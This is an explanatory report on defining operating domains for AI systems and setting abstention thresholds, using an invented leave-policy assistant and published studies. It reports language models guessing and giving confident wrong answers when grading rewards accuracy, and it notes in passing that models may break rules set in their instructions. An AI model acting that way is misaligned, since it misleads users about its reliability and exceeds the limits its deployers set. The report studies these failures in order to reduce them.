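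Ideally, the developer keeps dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. Wiesbrock admits that this is hardly possible systematically, but argues that a rough model of the population is better than none. The developer also needs to update the probabilities when use changes. Because a representative test set contains few rare cases, a developer who worries about a rare but lethal situation should test it separately.

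### What a human description can omit

All of these methods start with conditions that people thought to describe or record. Ryan and McDermid object that a model receives arrays of numbers and may respond to features that no person would put in an ODD. Fog is hard for human drivers, but it isn't necessarily what causes an image classifier to make mistakes. They show a picture of street art that a vision model classified as a bus. They also cite the 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle. The system kept changing its classification of her and lost information about her path. They argue that adding more detail to a human description may fill a few gaps while creating false confidence about the rest.

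Kaakai and colleagues describe the same problem in aviation, using the term "novelty" for data that satisfy the written ODD but would fall outside it if the description included a missing parameter. For example, a hospital's ODD might specify the language and type of document but not whether a table runs over a page break, even though the model's errors depend on it.

A study of driving images gives the objection some support. In *ODD-diLLMma*, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum ran three versions of openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance system, on the same images and counted an image as a failure if any two versions' steering angles differed by more than 45°. In samples of failures from two comma.ai datasets, 31% and 26% of the images were within the written ODD, so satisfying every written condition did not ensure consistent steering. These percentages are not failure rates on the road,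 and some of the failures may have had nothing to do with omitted features.

Ryan and McDermid would keep the human description as a starting point. They propose examining the model to find where its actual domain differs, then adding safeguards for the gaps. They would retrain the model only when a gap is serious and no other measure works better. They are unsure how feasible this is, and retraining can move the boundary again. A developer can begin more simply by recording errors, looking for features they share and adding those features to the ODD.

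### Drawing a boundary around free text

Descriptions of even familiar driving conditions can be vague. Hildebrandt and colleagues compared the public descriptions of ten features from comma.ai, General Motors and Tesla. General Motors excludes "rain" for its Super Cruise system, while comma.ai excludes "heavy rain". A driver can't tell from either term exactly when to stop using the system. When the researchers classified images, they had to meet, agree on rules and review every image again. One image showed a hiking trail, which violated none of the written conditions even though the developer clearly did not intend the system to drive there.

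Unlike rain, a "question about leave" has no natural unit of measurement. An employee who asks, "Can I take Friday off to see a lawyer about my manager?" is asking about leave, but the message may also concern a legal dispute. People can also phrase the same request in many ways or put two requests in one message.

Limiting a system's sources and outputs is often easier than describing every permitted question. A company can't list every question about leave, but it can name the two documents an assistant may use to answer them. Named items set a clear boundary. In Utah, for example, a list specifies the drugs whose prescriptions an AI system may renew. In a related proposal, *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering* (2026) recommends giving an AI system its technical, legal and institutional constraints in an explicit, structured form, and using them both to restrict and to evaluate its behavior.

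Hildebrandt and colleagues turned each written condition into a yes-or-no question. A company can also use such questions to test its wording, by having two employees separately apply them to the same 100 messages. If the employees often disagree about a condition, the company should rewrite it.

### A sample domain for a leave-policy assistant

*Responsible Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Herrera-Poyatos, Del Ser and colleagues, 2025) suggests that an ODD for an AI system should cover its users, tasks, data sources, location and forms of interaction. The following invented example applies these factors to a language model that answers employees' questions about leave.

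| Condition | Rule |
|---|---|
| Task | Explain what the company's written leave policy says |
| Users | Signed-in employees on UK contracts; no contractors or job applicants |
| Languages | Typed English or Polish; no speech or images |
| Sources | The current leave policy and holiday calendar, with HR approval from the past 12 months |
| Permitted outputs | A quotation with its section number, an explanation of up to 150 words, and a link to the leave form |
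| Forbidden actions | Approving or booking leave, opening personnel records, calculating personal balances, giving legal or medical advice |
| Exit triggers | A request outside these rules; no relevant passage; conflicting passages; an unavailable source; any mention of harassment, dismissal or a personal medical condition |
| Exit procedure | Stop without guessing, explain that HR must answer, and offer to forward the message; HR replies within one working day |

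"How much notice must I give for a week off?" is inside this domain. "How many days do I have left?" is outside it, because the answer requires a personnel record. A message with both questions needs its own rule. The simplest rule is to pass the whole message to HR, but that reduces coverage.

Suppose an employee writes, "My manager screams at me every day. Which leave can't he refuse?" The message does not contain the word "harassment", so a simple keyword filter would miss it. The company should add examples like this to the exit triggers and revise them as real messages arrive. It also needs software to enforce the rules, since a model may break rules that appear in its instructions.

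### Intended use and intended purpose

US regulations define the "intended uses" of a medical device by the objective intent of those legally responsible for its labeling. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can infer that intent from labels, advertising, statements and the product's design. If a company sells a chatbot for drafting letters and then advertises it as a way to choose drug doses, the new claim could make it a medical device. The FDA revised the definition in 2021 to clarify that an approved or cleared device does not gain a new intended use solely because the company knows that doctors use it in another way.

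The EU's AI Act defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider intends, including the specific context and conditions, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This definition is closer to an ODD than the US one is, because it expressly includes conditions of use. The intended purpose also helps determine whether a system counts as high-risk.

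Many of the duties that depend on this classification do not apply yet. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a 2026 amendment moved the main deadline for high-risk systems in eight listed areas to December 2, 2027. Other high-risk deadlines fall in August 2028. Employment is one of the eight areas, so if a company began using its leave assistant to decide whose requests to grant, the new use could be high-risk. According to *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026), a company that repurposes another firm's system in this way takes on the duties of a provider.

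A legal purpose can be much less precise than an ODD. "Helping radiologists find fractures" may be enough to identify a product's purpose, but it does not specify when software should reject a blurred X-ray. A stated purpose also does not always bind the user, since US doctors may generally use a device for purposes its manufacturer never intended. Vehicle law can combine a purpose with an ODD. A 2026 amendment to the European Commission's vehicle approval rules defines automated valet parking by its purpose, which is parking, and by the requirement that it operate within an ODD.

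## How should the threshold for abstaining be set?

An ODD excludes whole kinds of request, but some questions inside it are still harder than others. The leave assistant described above might be reliable on notice periods but unreliable on how sick leave affects holiday pay. With selective prediction, it can answer the first kind of question and pass the second to HR.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, treat such a system as a pair, written (f, g). The model f produces an answer for each case x. The selector g equals 1 if the system gives that answer and 0 if it replies "don't know". Two quantities describe how the pair performs:

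coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss(f(x), y) × g(x)] / coverage

Here y is the correct answer and E is the average over the cases the system will meet. If every error counts as a loss of 1, selective risk is the error rate among the answers given.

Most selectors compare a confidence score with an abstention threshold. Raising the threshold lowers coverage. It also lowers selective risk if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones.

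### Chow's rule

Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for trading errors against rejections. Suppose a wrong answer costs L, abstaining costs r and a right answer costs nothing. If the model has probability p of being right, answering costs (1 − p)L on average. The system should answer when this is less than r:

(1 − p)L < r, which means p > 1 − r/L

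If a wrong answer about leave costs the company $100 in payroll corrections and passing a question to HR costs $5, the threshold is 1 − 5/100 = 0.95. At exactly 0.95, answering and passing the question to HR both cost $5 on average, so either is fine.

The threshold changes with the costs. If HR is so busy in December that each referral costs $40, the threshold falls to 0.60. If a wrong answer about parental leave costs $1,000, the threshold for those questions rises to 0.995. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the cost of abstaining, as a fraction of the cost of an error, vary from case to case.

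Right answers usually have some value too. Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, give a more general rule:

threshold = A / (A + B)

Let A be the gain from withholding a wrong answer instead of giving it, and B the gain from giving a right answer instead of withholding it. If a wrong answer costs the company $100, withholding an answer costs $5, and a right answer is worth $10, then A is 100 − 5 = $95 and B is 10 + 5 = $15. The threshold is A/(A + B) = 95/110, or about 0.86. Leaving out the $10 would raise it to 0.95 and make the assistant too cautious.

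These formulas work only if the model's confidence score matches the probability that its answer is right. If answers with a score of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, each one costs $20 on average, four times as much as asking HR. Subramani and colleagues report that language models are often overconfident, so a company can't simply put a model's raw confidence into the formulas.

Good calibration is not enough either. If a model is right on 93.4% of questions, a program that assigns 93.4% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. But because it gives easy and hard questions the same confidence, it would decline all of them at a threshold of 95%.

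Sometimes nobody can sensibly quantify the harm of errors and abstentions, as in Geifman and El-Yaniv's example of an autopilot that disengages. A developer can instead set a maximum selective risk and have the system answer as many cases as possible, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that the best strategy has the same form in all of these versions. The system answers cases whose expected loss is below some cutoff and declines those above it, and the versions differ only in how the cutoff is found.

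### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. To draw one, the company could run the assistant on 1,000 old questions, check its answers and sort them from most to least confident. The table gives three points on an invented curve.

| Questions answered | Coverage | Total errors | Selective risk | Errors among the questions just added |
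|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 600 | 60% | 6 | 1.0% | 6 of 600 (1%) |
| Top 850 | 85% | 21 | 2.5% | 15 of 250 (6%) |
| All 1,000 | 100% | 66 | 6.6% | 45 of 150 (30%) |

Declining the last 150 questions removes more than two-thirds of the errors. Whether to decline the middle 250 as well depends on how much errors and referrals cost. At $100 per error and $5 per referral, answering 600 questions costs $600 in errors and $2,000 in referrals, a total of $2,600. Answering 850 costs $2,850, and answering all 1,000 costs $6,600, so 60% coverage is the cheapest of the three. If a referral cost $10, answering 600 would cost $4,600 and answering 850 would cost $3,600, so 85% coverage would be cheapest.

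The selective risk of 2.5% at 85% coverage can be misleading because it is an average that includes the 600 easiest questions. The 250 questions just added have an error rate of 6%, above the 5% chance of error that Chow's rule allows, so answering one costs $6 on average, compared with $5 for passing it to HR.

### Why one summary number can mislead

Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which is the average selective risk across all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, uses this area to compare methods for deciding when a model should decline to caption an image.

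Franc and colleagues point out that the area measures expected performance when someone picks the target coverage at random. This measure is reasonable for comparing methods in general, but a company picks one threshold and uses it every day.

Suppose the company has a second confidence signal for the same 1,000 answers. When the answers are ranked by this signal, there are no errors in the top 300, 9 in the next 300, 12 in the next 250 and 45 in the last 150. If the errors are spread evenly within each band, the area under the risk-coverage curve is about 1.5% for the new signal and 1.8% for the old one, so the new signal is better by this measure. But at 60% coverage, its selective risk is 1.5%, compared with 1.0% for the old signal. If the company wanted a selective risk of 1%, it could answer 60% of questions with the old signal but only 45% with the new one.

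Subramani and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models. They scored confidence signals by how useful the resulting decisions were, from 0 for always choosing wrongly to 1 for always choosing correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, they compared the models' raw confidence with a signal trained on the models' internal activations. At low thresholds, which suit low-risk tasks, raw confidence scored 0.90 and the trained signal scored 0.91. At high thresholds, the scores were 0.54 and 0.80. A developer who tested the signals only on a low-risk task would have seen almost no reason to prefer either.

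### From a sample to a guarantee

The assistant made 6 errors in its 600 most confident answers, but its true error rate at that threshold might be higher than 1%. The sample may have been lucky. The Clopper–Pearson bound allows for this by finding the highest true error rate at which so few errors would still be reasonably likely. If the assistant made k errors in n answers, the bound is the value b that solves:

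P(k or fewer errors in n answers, if the true error rate is b) = δ

The company accepts a chance δ that the selective risk is higher than b. With 6 errors in 600 answers and δ at 5%, b is about 2.0%, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that the selective risk is at most about 2.0%.

This works for a threshold chosen in advance. If the company tries many thresholds and keeps the one with the best result, that result is more likely to look good by chance. The usual remedy is to divide δ among the thresholds.

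Geifman and El-Yaniv do this with a procedure called Selection with Guaranteed Risk:

1. Sort the labeled cases by confidence.
2. Try a threshold in the middle and calculate the upper bound on its selective risk.
3. If the bound is below the target, try a lower threshold to answer more cases. Otherwise, try a higher one.
4. Keep halving the remaining range, and report the final threshold with its bound.

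With 5,000 labeled cases, the search takes 13 steps, so each bound uses δ/13. The true selective risk then exceeds the reported bound with probability less than δ. The guarantee assumes that the labeled cases and future cases are independent draws from the same distribution. It holds even if the confidence score is poor, but the system may then have to decline most cases, or the final bound may be well above the target.

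They tested the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using a network that misclassified about 6.5% of the images. They set δ at 0.1%. With a target error rate of 1%, the system answered 78.6% of new images and erred on 0.92% of those. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% and erred on 4.9% of those.

### A version for language models

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) applies the same idea to written answers. The developer fixes K thresholds before looking at the results and calculates an upper bound for each, using δ/K. Of the thresholds whose bounds are at or below the target, the system uses the one that lets it answer the most questions. If no threshold passes, the method returns no threshold.

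Suppose the company had chosen the three cutoffs in the earlier table in advance. For all three bounds to hold at once with 95% probability, each must use a δ of 5%/3, or about 1.7%.

| Coverage | Observed selective risk | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.0% | 2.3% | 6.8% |
| 85% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| 100% | 6.6% | 8.5% | 11.1% |

The company could answer 85% of questions with a target of 4%, and 60% with a target of 3%. No threshold meets a target of 2%, even though the observed rate at 60% coverage is 1%, so the company would need more test questions or a better model. The Hoeffding bound has a simpler formula, the observed rate plus √(ln(1/δ)/2n), but it is so much looser here that choosing it could by itself stop the company from using the assistant.

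Dong and Shinnou found the same difference in experiments with seven small open models. Qwen2.5-14B got 16.8% of questions wrong in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday reasoning. With a target error rate of 5% and the Clopper–Pearson version, the model answered 66.1% of the questions and got 4.4% of those wrong. The Hoeffding version found no threshold in 19 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other splits, the model answered 44.6% of the questions.

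These results support the method in general, but the theorem doesn't quite cover them. In the experiments, Dong and Shinnou scanned all the observed scores and used the full δ at each one. They argue this is reasonable because risk changes fairly steadily with the threshold, but acknowledge that the exact guarantee applies most clearly to a list of thresholds fixed in advance.

The theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the method either returns no threshold or returns one that meets the target, so finding no threshold counts as a success. With a target of 5%, the method found no threshold for Vicuna-13B, a weaker model, in 86 of 100 splits. In the other 14, the model's error rate averaged 5.5%. If only 14% of samples produce a threshold, up to 5/14 of those thresholds, or about 36%, could miss the target without breaking a 95% guarantee. A developer who gets a threshold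 only after many failed attempts should test it again on new data.

### Conformal risk control

The method in *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) instead limits the expected loss on the next case. It assigns that case the maximum possible loss, then picks the least cautious setting that still meets the target. With 999 calibration questions, a maximum loss of 1 and a target of 2%, the assistant may make at most 19 errors on the calibration questions, because (19 + 1)/1,000 is 2%.

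The method assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them was equally likely. It also requires a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. A loss of one for each wrong answer and zero for a right answer or a refusal meets this requirement.

But that loss measures wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system declines. An assistant that answers only 2% of questions and gets half of those wrong has a loss of 1%, but anyone who receives an answer from it faces a 50% chance of error.

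The error rate among answers can't simply replace this loss, because it may rise as the system becomes more cautious. When the system declines a question that the model would have answered correctly, the number of errors stays the same but the number of answers falls. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail by almost any amount if the loss is allowed to rise with caution.

Two papers from 2026 extend the method to selective risk. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) adds a correction that depends on how much removing one calibration case changes the chosen threshold. In a test with 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, the original method fell very slightly short of the 90% accuracy target and the corrected method slightly exceeded it. The correction was only 0.6 percentage points, but Angelopoulos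 estimated it by resampling the data and has not proved that such estimates are always reliable.

Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a weaker guarantee, which holds only as the calibration set grows without limit, so that their system can answer more questions. It answered 58.7% of the medical exam questions in MedMCQA with an error rate of 13.8%, against a target of 15%. A method based on the Hoeffding bound answered about 7.4 percentage points fewer.

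### What the guarantees mean

| Method | What it controls | Probability | Assumption about future cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | The error rate among answers is no higher than the reported bound | At least 1 − δ over possible calibration samples | Independent draws from the same distribution as the sample |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues | The expected loss on the next case is no higher than the target | None stated separately, since the guarantee is an average over samples and cases | Exchangeable with the sample |
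| Dong and Shinnou | The error rate among answers is no higher than the target, or the method returns no threshold | At least 1 − δ over possible calibration samples | Described as exchangeable, though the proof uses independent draws |

Because a company normally calibrates its system once, it matters whether a guarantee covers the average error rate across possible calibration samples or the probability of meeting the target. Suppose half of all possible calibration samples lead to an error rate of 4% and half to 6%. A guarantee of 5% on average holds, but half of the companies using the method exceed 5%. If the guarantee instead held the error rate to 5% with 95% probability, at most one company in 20 would exceed the target, though that company might exceed it by a lot without knowing. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language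 Models* (2026) cautions that such guarantees concern different quantities, so they don't form a simple ranking from weak to strong.

These guarantees all concern averages over many cases, not individual answers, and they depend on future cases resembling the calibration sample. A radiology department that changes its scanner, for example, may need a new threshold even if its software stays the same.

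Rewording a language model's prompt can make its threshold unreliable. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with a target error rate of 10%. When they changed the prompt to ask for explicit reasoning steps, the model erred on 20.3% of the questions it answered. A new threshold reduced this to 6.7%, but the share of questions the model answered fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A third prompt, in formal academic language, needed no adjustment. Developers can't easily tell in advance which changes are harmless, so recalibrating after each one is safer.

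Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) describes a rule that updates the threshold after every case, using feedback on the result. This approach suits tasks where someone soon learns whether an answer was right. It would work less well for the leave assistant, since an employee might not discover a mistake until the next payslip.

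### When one group has more errors

The leave assistant accepts questions in English and Polish. Suppose 800 of the 850 questions it answers are in English and the other 50 are in Polish.

| Language | Answers | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 800 | 11 | 1.4% |
| Polish | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Both | 850 | 21 | 2.5% |

The company's 4% guarantee still holds for all answers together, but one in five answers in Polish is wrong. The overall error rate also depends on the mix of languages, as in Wiesbrock's example of cats and dogs. If Polish speakers received 200 of every 850 answers, it would rise to about 5.8%.

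Group-conditional control sets a separate threshold for each group and requires every group to meet the target. If every group has an error rate below 4%, the overall rate stays below 4% even when the mix of groups changes, as long as the questions within each group stay similar.

Guaranteeing the error rate for each language separately lowers coverage, partly because each group has less data. For both guarantees to hold with 95% probability, the company can require 97.5% for each language. The English answers pass easily. The Polish answers fail, and a stricter threshold would not help yet. Even 50 Polish answers with no errors would only establish an error rate below 7.1%, and the company would need 91 error-free answers to get below 4%. Until it has more Polish test questions, the company must pass all questions in Polish to HR, so coverage drops from 85% to 80%. Polish speakers then avoid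 the wrong answers, but they wait up to a working day for a reply that their colleagues get at once, so collecting the missing data matters for fairness as well as efficiency.

Salem and colleagues tested how much the mix of cases matters. They chose thresholds for three small models using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with a target error rate of 10%. They then tested the models on a set in which half the questions were hard. With a single threshold, Qwen3-4B exceeded the target in 47% of trials and Llama-3.1-8B in 32%. With a separate threshold for each level of difficulty, neither model exceeded the target in any trial. Gemma-3-4B improved only from 15% of trials to 11%, because its confidence scores did not separate right answers from wrong ones well.

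Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, so the test itself might have caused the single threshold to fail. When they used a different model's confidence instead, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials. Even before the mix changed, it exceeded the target in 9% to 11% of trials, when the intended limit was 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that they chose among 100 thresholds without dividing δ among them.

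Their own method arranges groups in a hierarchy, such as all questions, then subjects, then levels of difficulty. It divides δ among all the groups and tries the threshold for the most specific group first. If the model's confidence in an answer is below that threshold, or the group has too little data to set one, the method tries the next broader group. This helps small groups but weakens their protection. For a question answered under the broadest threshold, the guarantee applies only to all the questions that reach that level taken together, and these may come from many groups.

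| Model | Coverage, single threshold | Coverage, hierarchy | Error rate, single threshold | Error rate, hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 84.9% | 47.8% | 7.0% | 1.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5% | 47.5% | 6.7% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 29.4% | 8.4% | 5.4% | 2.5% |

The hierarchy kept the first two models within the target in all 500 trials, but it lowered their coverage by 37 and 22 percentage points. Much of that loss was unnecessary for meeting the target, because their error rates of about 2% are far below the permitted 10%. A developer who can collect more calibration data for each group should be able to recover some of the lost coverage.

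The company also has to choose the groups. If it sets thresholds by language but the assistant's errors fall mainly on part-time staff, the thresholds may not help them. The company can't add every possible group, because each one takes a share of δ and needs enough data of its own. It could start with groups that have higher error rates in its records, and with any group for whom a wrong answer would be unusually harmful.

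## Do language models know when to abstain?

To apply an abstention threshold, a developer needs a confidence score for each answer. Language models don't produce a standard score for a whole answer, so developers have to choose how to calculate one.

### Five ways to measure confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability of the whole answer. Suppose the leave assistant answers a question about notice with "28 days". If it gives "28" a probability of 0.9 and "days" 0.8, the answer has a probability of 0.72. This product shrinks as answers get longer, so developers often use an average per token instead, which is about 0.85 here. Both figures take almost no extra computation, because the model has already calculated the token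 probabilities. However, if the model splits its probability evenly between "28 days" and "four weeks", each answer gets a probability of only 0.5, even though they mean the same thing.

A developer can also ask the model to state how sure it is as a percentage, which doesn't require access to token probabilities. But the model generates this percentage as it does any other text, and *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) notes that earlier studies found the percentage's reliability depends strongly on how the developer asks for it.

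A third signal is agreement among repeated answers. Suppose the assistant answers the same question five times, with "28 days" three times, "four weeks" once and "20 days" once. Grouping the answers by meaning gives one group with 4/5 of them and another with 1/5. A measure called semantic entropy turns these shares into a single number. In a simple version, where q is each group's share, it is:

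entropy = −Σ q ln q

The result here is 0.50. It would be 0 if all five answers agreed and 1.61 if all five differed, so a low number means high confidence. This method handles different phrasings, but it requires five answers instead of one, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

For the fourth signal, the developer shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is true or false. The score is the probability the model assigns to "True" divided by the combined probability of "True" and "False". If "True" has a probability of 0.6 and "False" has 0.2, the score is 0.75.

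Finally, a developer can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is right from the model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. Training a probe requires some answers already marked right or wrong, but sometimes not many. Subramani and colleagues tested probes on tool calls, in which a model writes a command for other software. For one model with 12 billion parameters, most of their probes did better with 25 marked examples than recalibrated token probabilities did with 1,000. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see its activations, so it would have to use one of the other signals.

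Signals that take more computation are not always much better at showing when a model should abstain. Yang and colleagues compared several signals on mathematics problems with Qwen3-4B. They scored each signal from 0 to 1, giving equal weight to recognizing problems the model can solve and problems it can't. Agreement among five answers scored 0.78, semantic entropy scored 0.75, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76.

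### Can a model check its own answers?

In May 2026, Phalod tested self-checking on five open models with one to eight billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from ARC-Challenge, which has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. Each model picked the option with the highest average token probability and then judged whether that option was correct. Phalod compared this self-check with the average and total probability of each option. The results below are for Qwen-7B.

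| Test | Confidence signal | Error rate at 80% coverage | Error rate at 50% coverage | Coverage at an error rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Average token probability | 36.9% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| ARC-Challenge | Self-check | 27.1% | 12.1% | 46.3% |
| ARC-Challenge | Total token probability | 23.5% | 14.8% | 33.4% |
| TruthfulQA | Average token probability | 44.4% | 39.2% | 0.4% |
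| TruthfulQA | Self-check | 39.5% | 35.1% | 0.3% |
| TruthfulQA | Total token probability | 37.5% | 25.7% | 11.8% |

On ARC-Challenge, the self-check did far better than average probability, a weak baseline that barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Total probability, which needs no second step, had a lower error rate than the self-check at 80% coverage but a higher one at 50%. Total probability sometimes picks a different option, so its lower error rate at 80% may come from better answers as well as better confidence scores.

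The self-check helped much less on TruthfulQA. Phalod suggests this may be because a model can detect shaky reasoning more easily than a fluent falsehood. A model that learned a misconception in training may well repeat it when checking its answer.

Self-checking can also do harm. With TinyLlama on TruthfulQA, a randomly chosen right answer got a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one only 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Model size alone doesn't explain the differences. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B is slightly larger than Qwen-7B, but it did worse with the self-check than with average probability on both tests.

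### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns none. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but its instructions suggested that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a falsehood.

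Developers use accuracy scores to decide which version of a model to keep, which can favor models that guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. It still had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

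Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in each question. A right answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). If the model has probability p of being right, answering is worthwhile when its expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives:

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0

p − t > 0, which means p > t

The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50%, 3 points at 75%, 9 points at 90% and 19 points at the leave assistant's threshold of 95%. The 19-point penalty matches the costs that produced the 95% threshold under Chow's rule. Compared with passing a question to HR, a wrong answer costs an extra $95, which is 19 times the $5 that a right answer saves.

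Teachers have long penalized wrong answers. Some earlier tests of language models did too, but most of them didn't tell the model about the penalty. Stating the confidence threshold for answering lets one model do well at every level of risk, by guessing when the penalty for errors is small and abstaining when it is large. The proposal also applies this rule to the tests developers already compete on, because a separate hallucination test would have little influence if all the others still rewarded guessing.

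### What happened when models were told the stakes

Kalai and colleagues tried the idea on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a safeguard in which a model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers are inconsistent. The table shows the results when the questions did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores.

| Model | Right, without safeguard | Wrong, without safeguard | Right, with safeguard | Wrong, with safeguard |
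|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The safeguard removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's errors and one-seventh of its right answers. Using it would lower every model's score on a leaderboard that counts only right answers, but would raise every model's score if each wrong answer subtracted one point.

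The researchers then added the scoring rule to each question. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough. Without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 9, answering was worthwhile only with more than 90% confidence, but the negative scores mean that more than 10% of each model's answers were wrong.

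These results show that the scoring rule can determine whether a useful safeguard looks like an improvement, but they do not show that training on the new scores would fix overconfidence. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a threshold, so tests without one are closer to ordinary use.

### Training a model to abstain

Developers can train a model to say "I don't know", or leave the model unchanged and withhold its low-confidence answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They adjusted the confidence threshold until both approaches answered the same share of questions, because comparing raw error rates would have been misleading. A model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right may be no better at abstaining than one that answers 80% and gets 90% right,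 since the second might also reach 99% on its most confident 5%.

They also separated two reasons why training might help: the model may answer better, or it may choose better which answers to withhold. Suppose a model would get 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it declines 20 questions, including 15 that it would have got wrong. Among the other 80, it corrects five old mistakes and makes one new one. That leaves 40 − 15 − 4 = 21 errors in 80 answers, or about 26%. In general:

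error rate = r₀/c − A − D(1 − c)/c

Here r₀ is the original error rate, c is coverage, A is the net number of corrected answers divided by the number of answers given, and D is the share of declined questions that the model would originally have got wrong. In the example, A is 4/80 and D is 15/20.

The experiment used three open models with seven or eight billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions. TruthRL, the strongest of the three training methods, gives a model one point for a right answer, none for abstaining and minus one for a wrong answer. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL-trained models declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. Abstaining whenever semantic entropy exceeded a threshold achieved 84.6% without any training. TruthRL's remaining advantage over this method came from better answers.

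This suggested a third approach of training the model only for accuracy and then applying a threshold. The table gives average error rates. Coverage is the same within each row but differs between rows.

| Method for training abstention | Trained to abstain | Original model with semantic entropy | Model trained for accuracy, with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 20.9% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
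| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 26.0% |

The third approach had the lowest average error rate in every row, but its lead over TruthRL depended on one model, Qwen3-8B. On the other two models, it did slightly worse than TruthRL on average across the TruthRL rewards tested. Training for accuracy also weakened some confidence signals, so developers need to fit a new probe afterward.

A threshold stated in the question is also easier to adjust than a training reward. Zhang and colleagues retrained TruthRL with rewards for abstaining of −0.5, 0 and 0.5 points, which should make answering worthwhile above 25%, 50% and 75% confidence. But Qwen2.5-7B answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of one set of trivia questions. In eight of nine combinations of model and test, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points. Changing a training reward may therefore not be enough to control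 guessing, although the experiment did not test stating a threshold in every question.

Training a model to abstain can also make it worse at the tasks themselves. When Yang and colleagues trained models to output only a decision to solve a problem or delegate it, the models kept on average 34% of their original performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct decisions, preserved all of it. Developers who train a model to abstain should therefore retest its performance on ordinary tasks.

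### Questions that nobody could answer

A model may also need to abstain because the question is faulty. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dog owner who asks how much of a drug to give when the prescription is 5 milligrams per kilogram, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. A good response would be to ask for the weight.

AbstentionBench draws more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. A question may lack necessary details, rest on a false premise, concern events after a model's training, have no known answer or depend on personal opinion. The researchers made some of the mathematics questions by deleting necessary information from ordinary problems.

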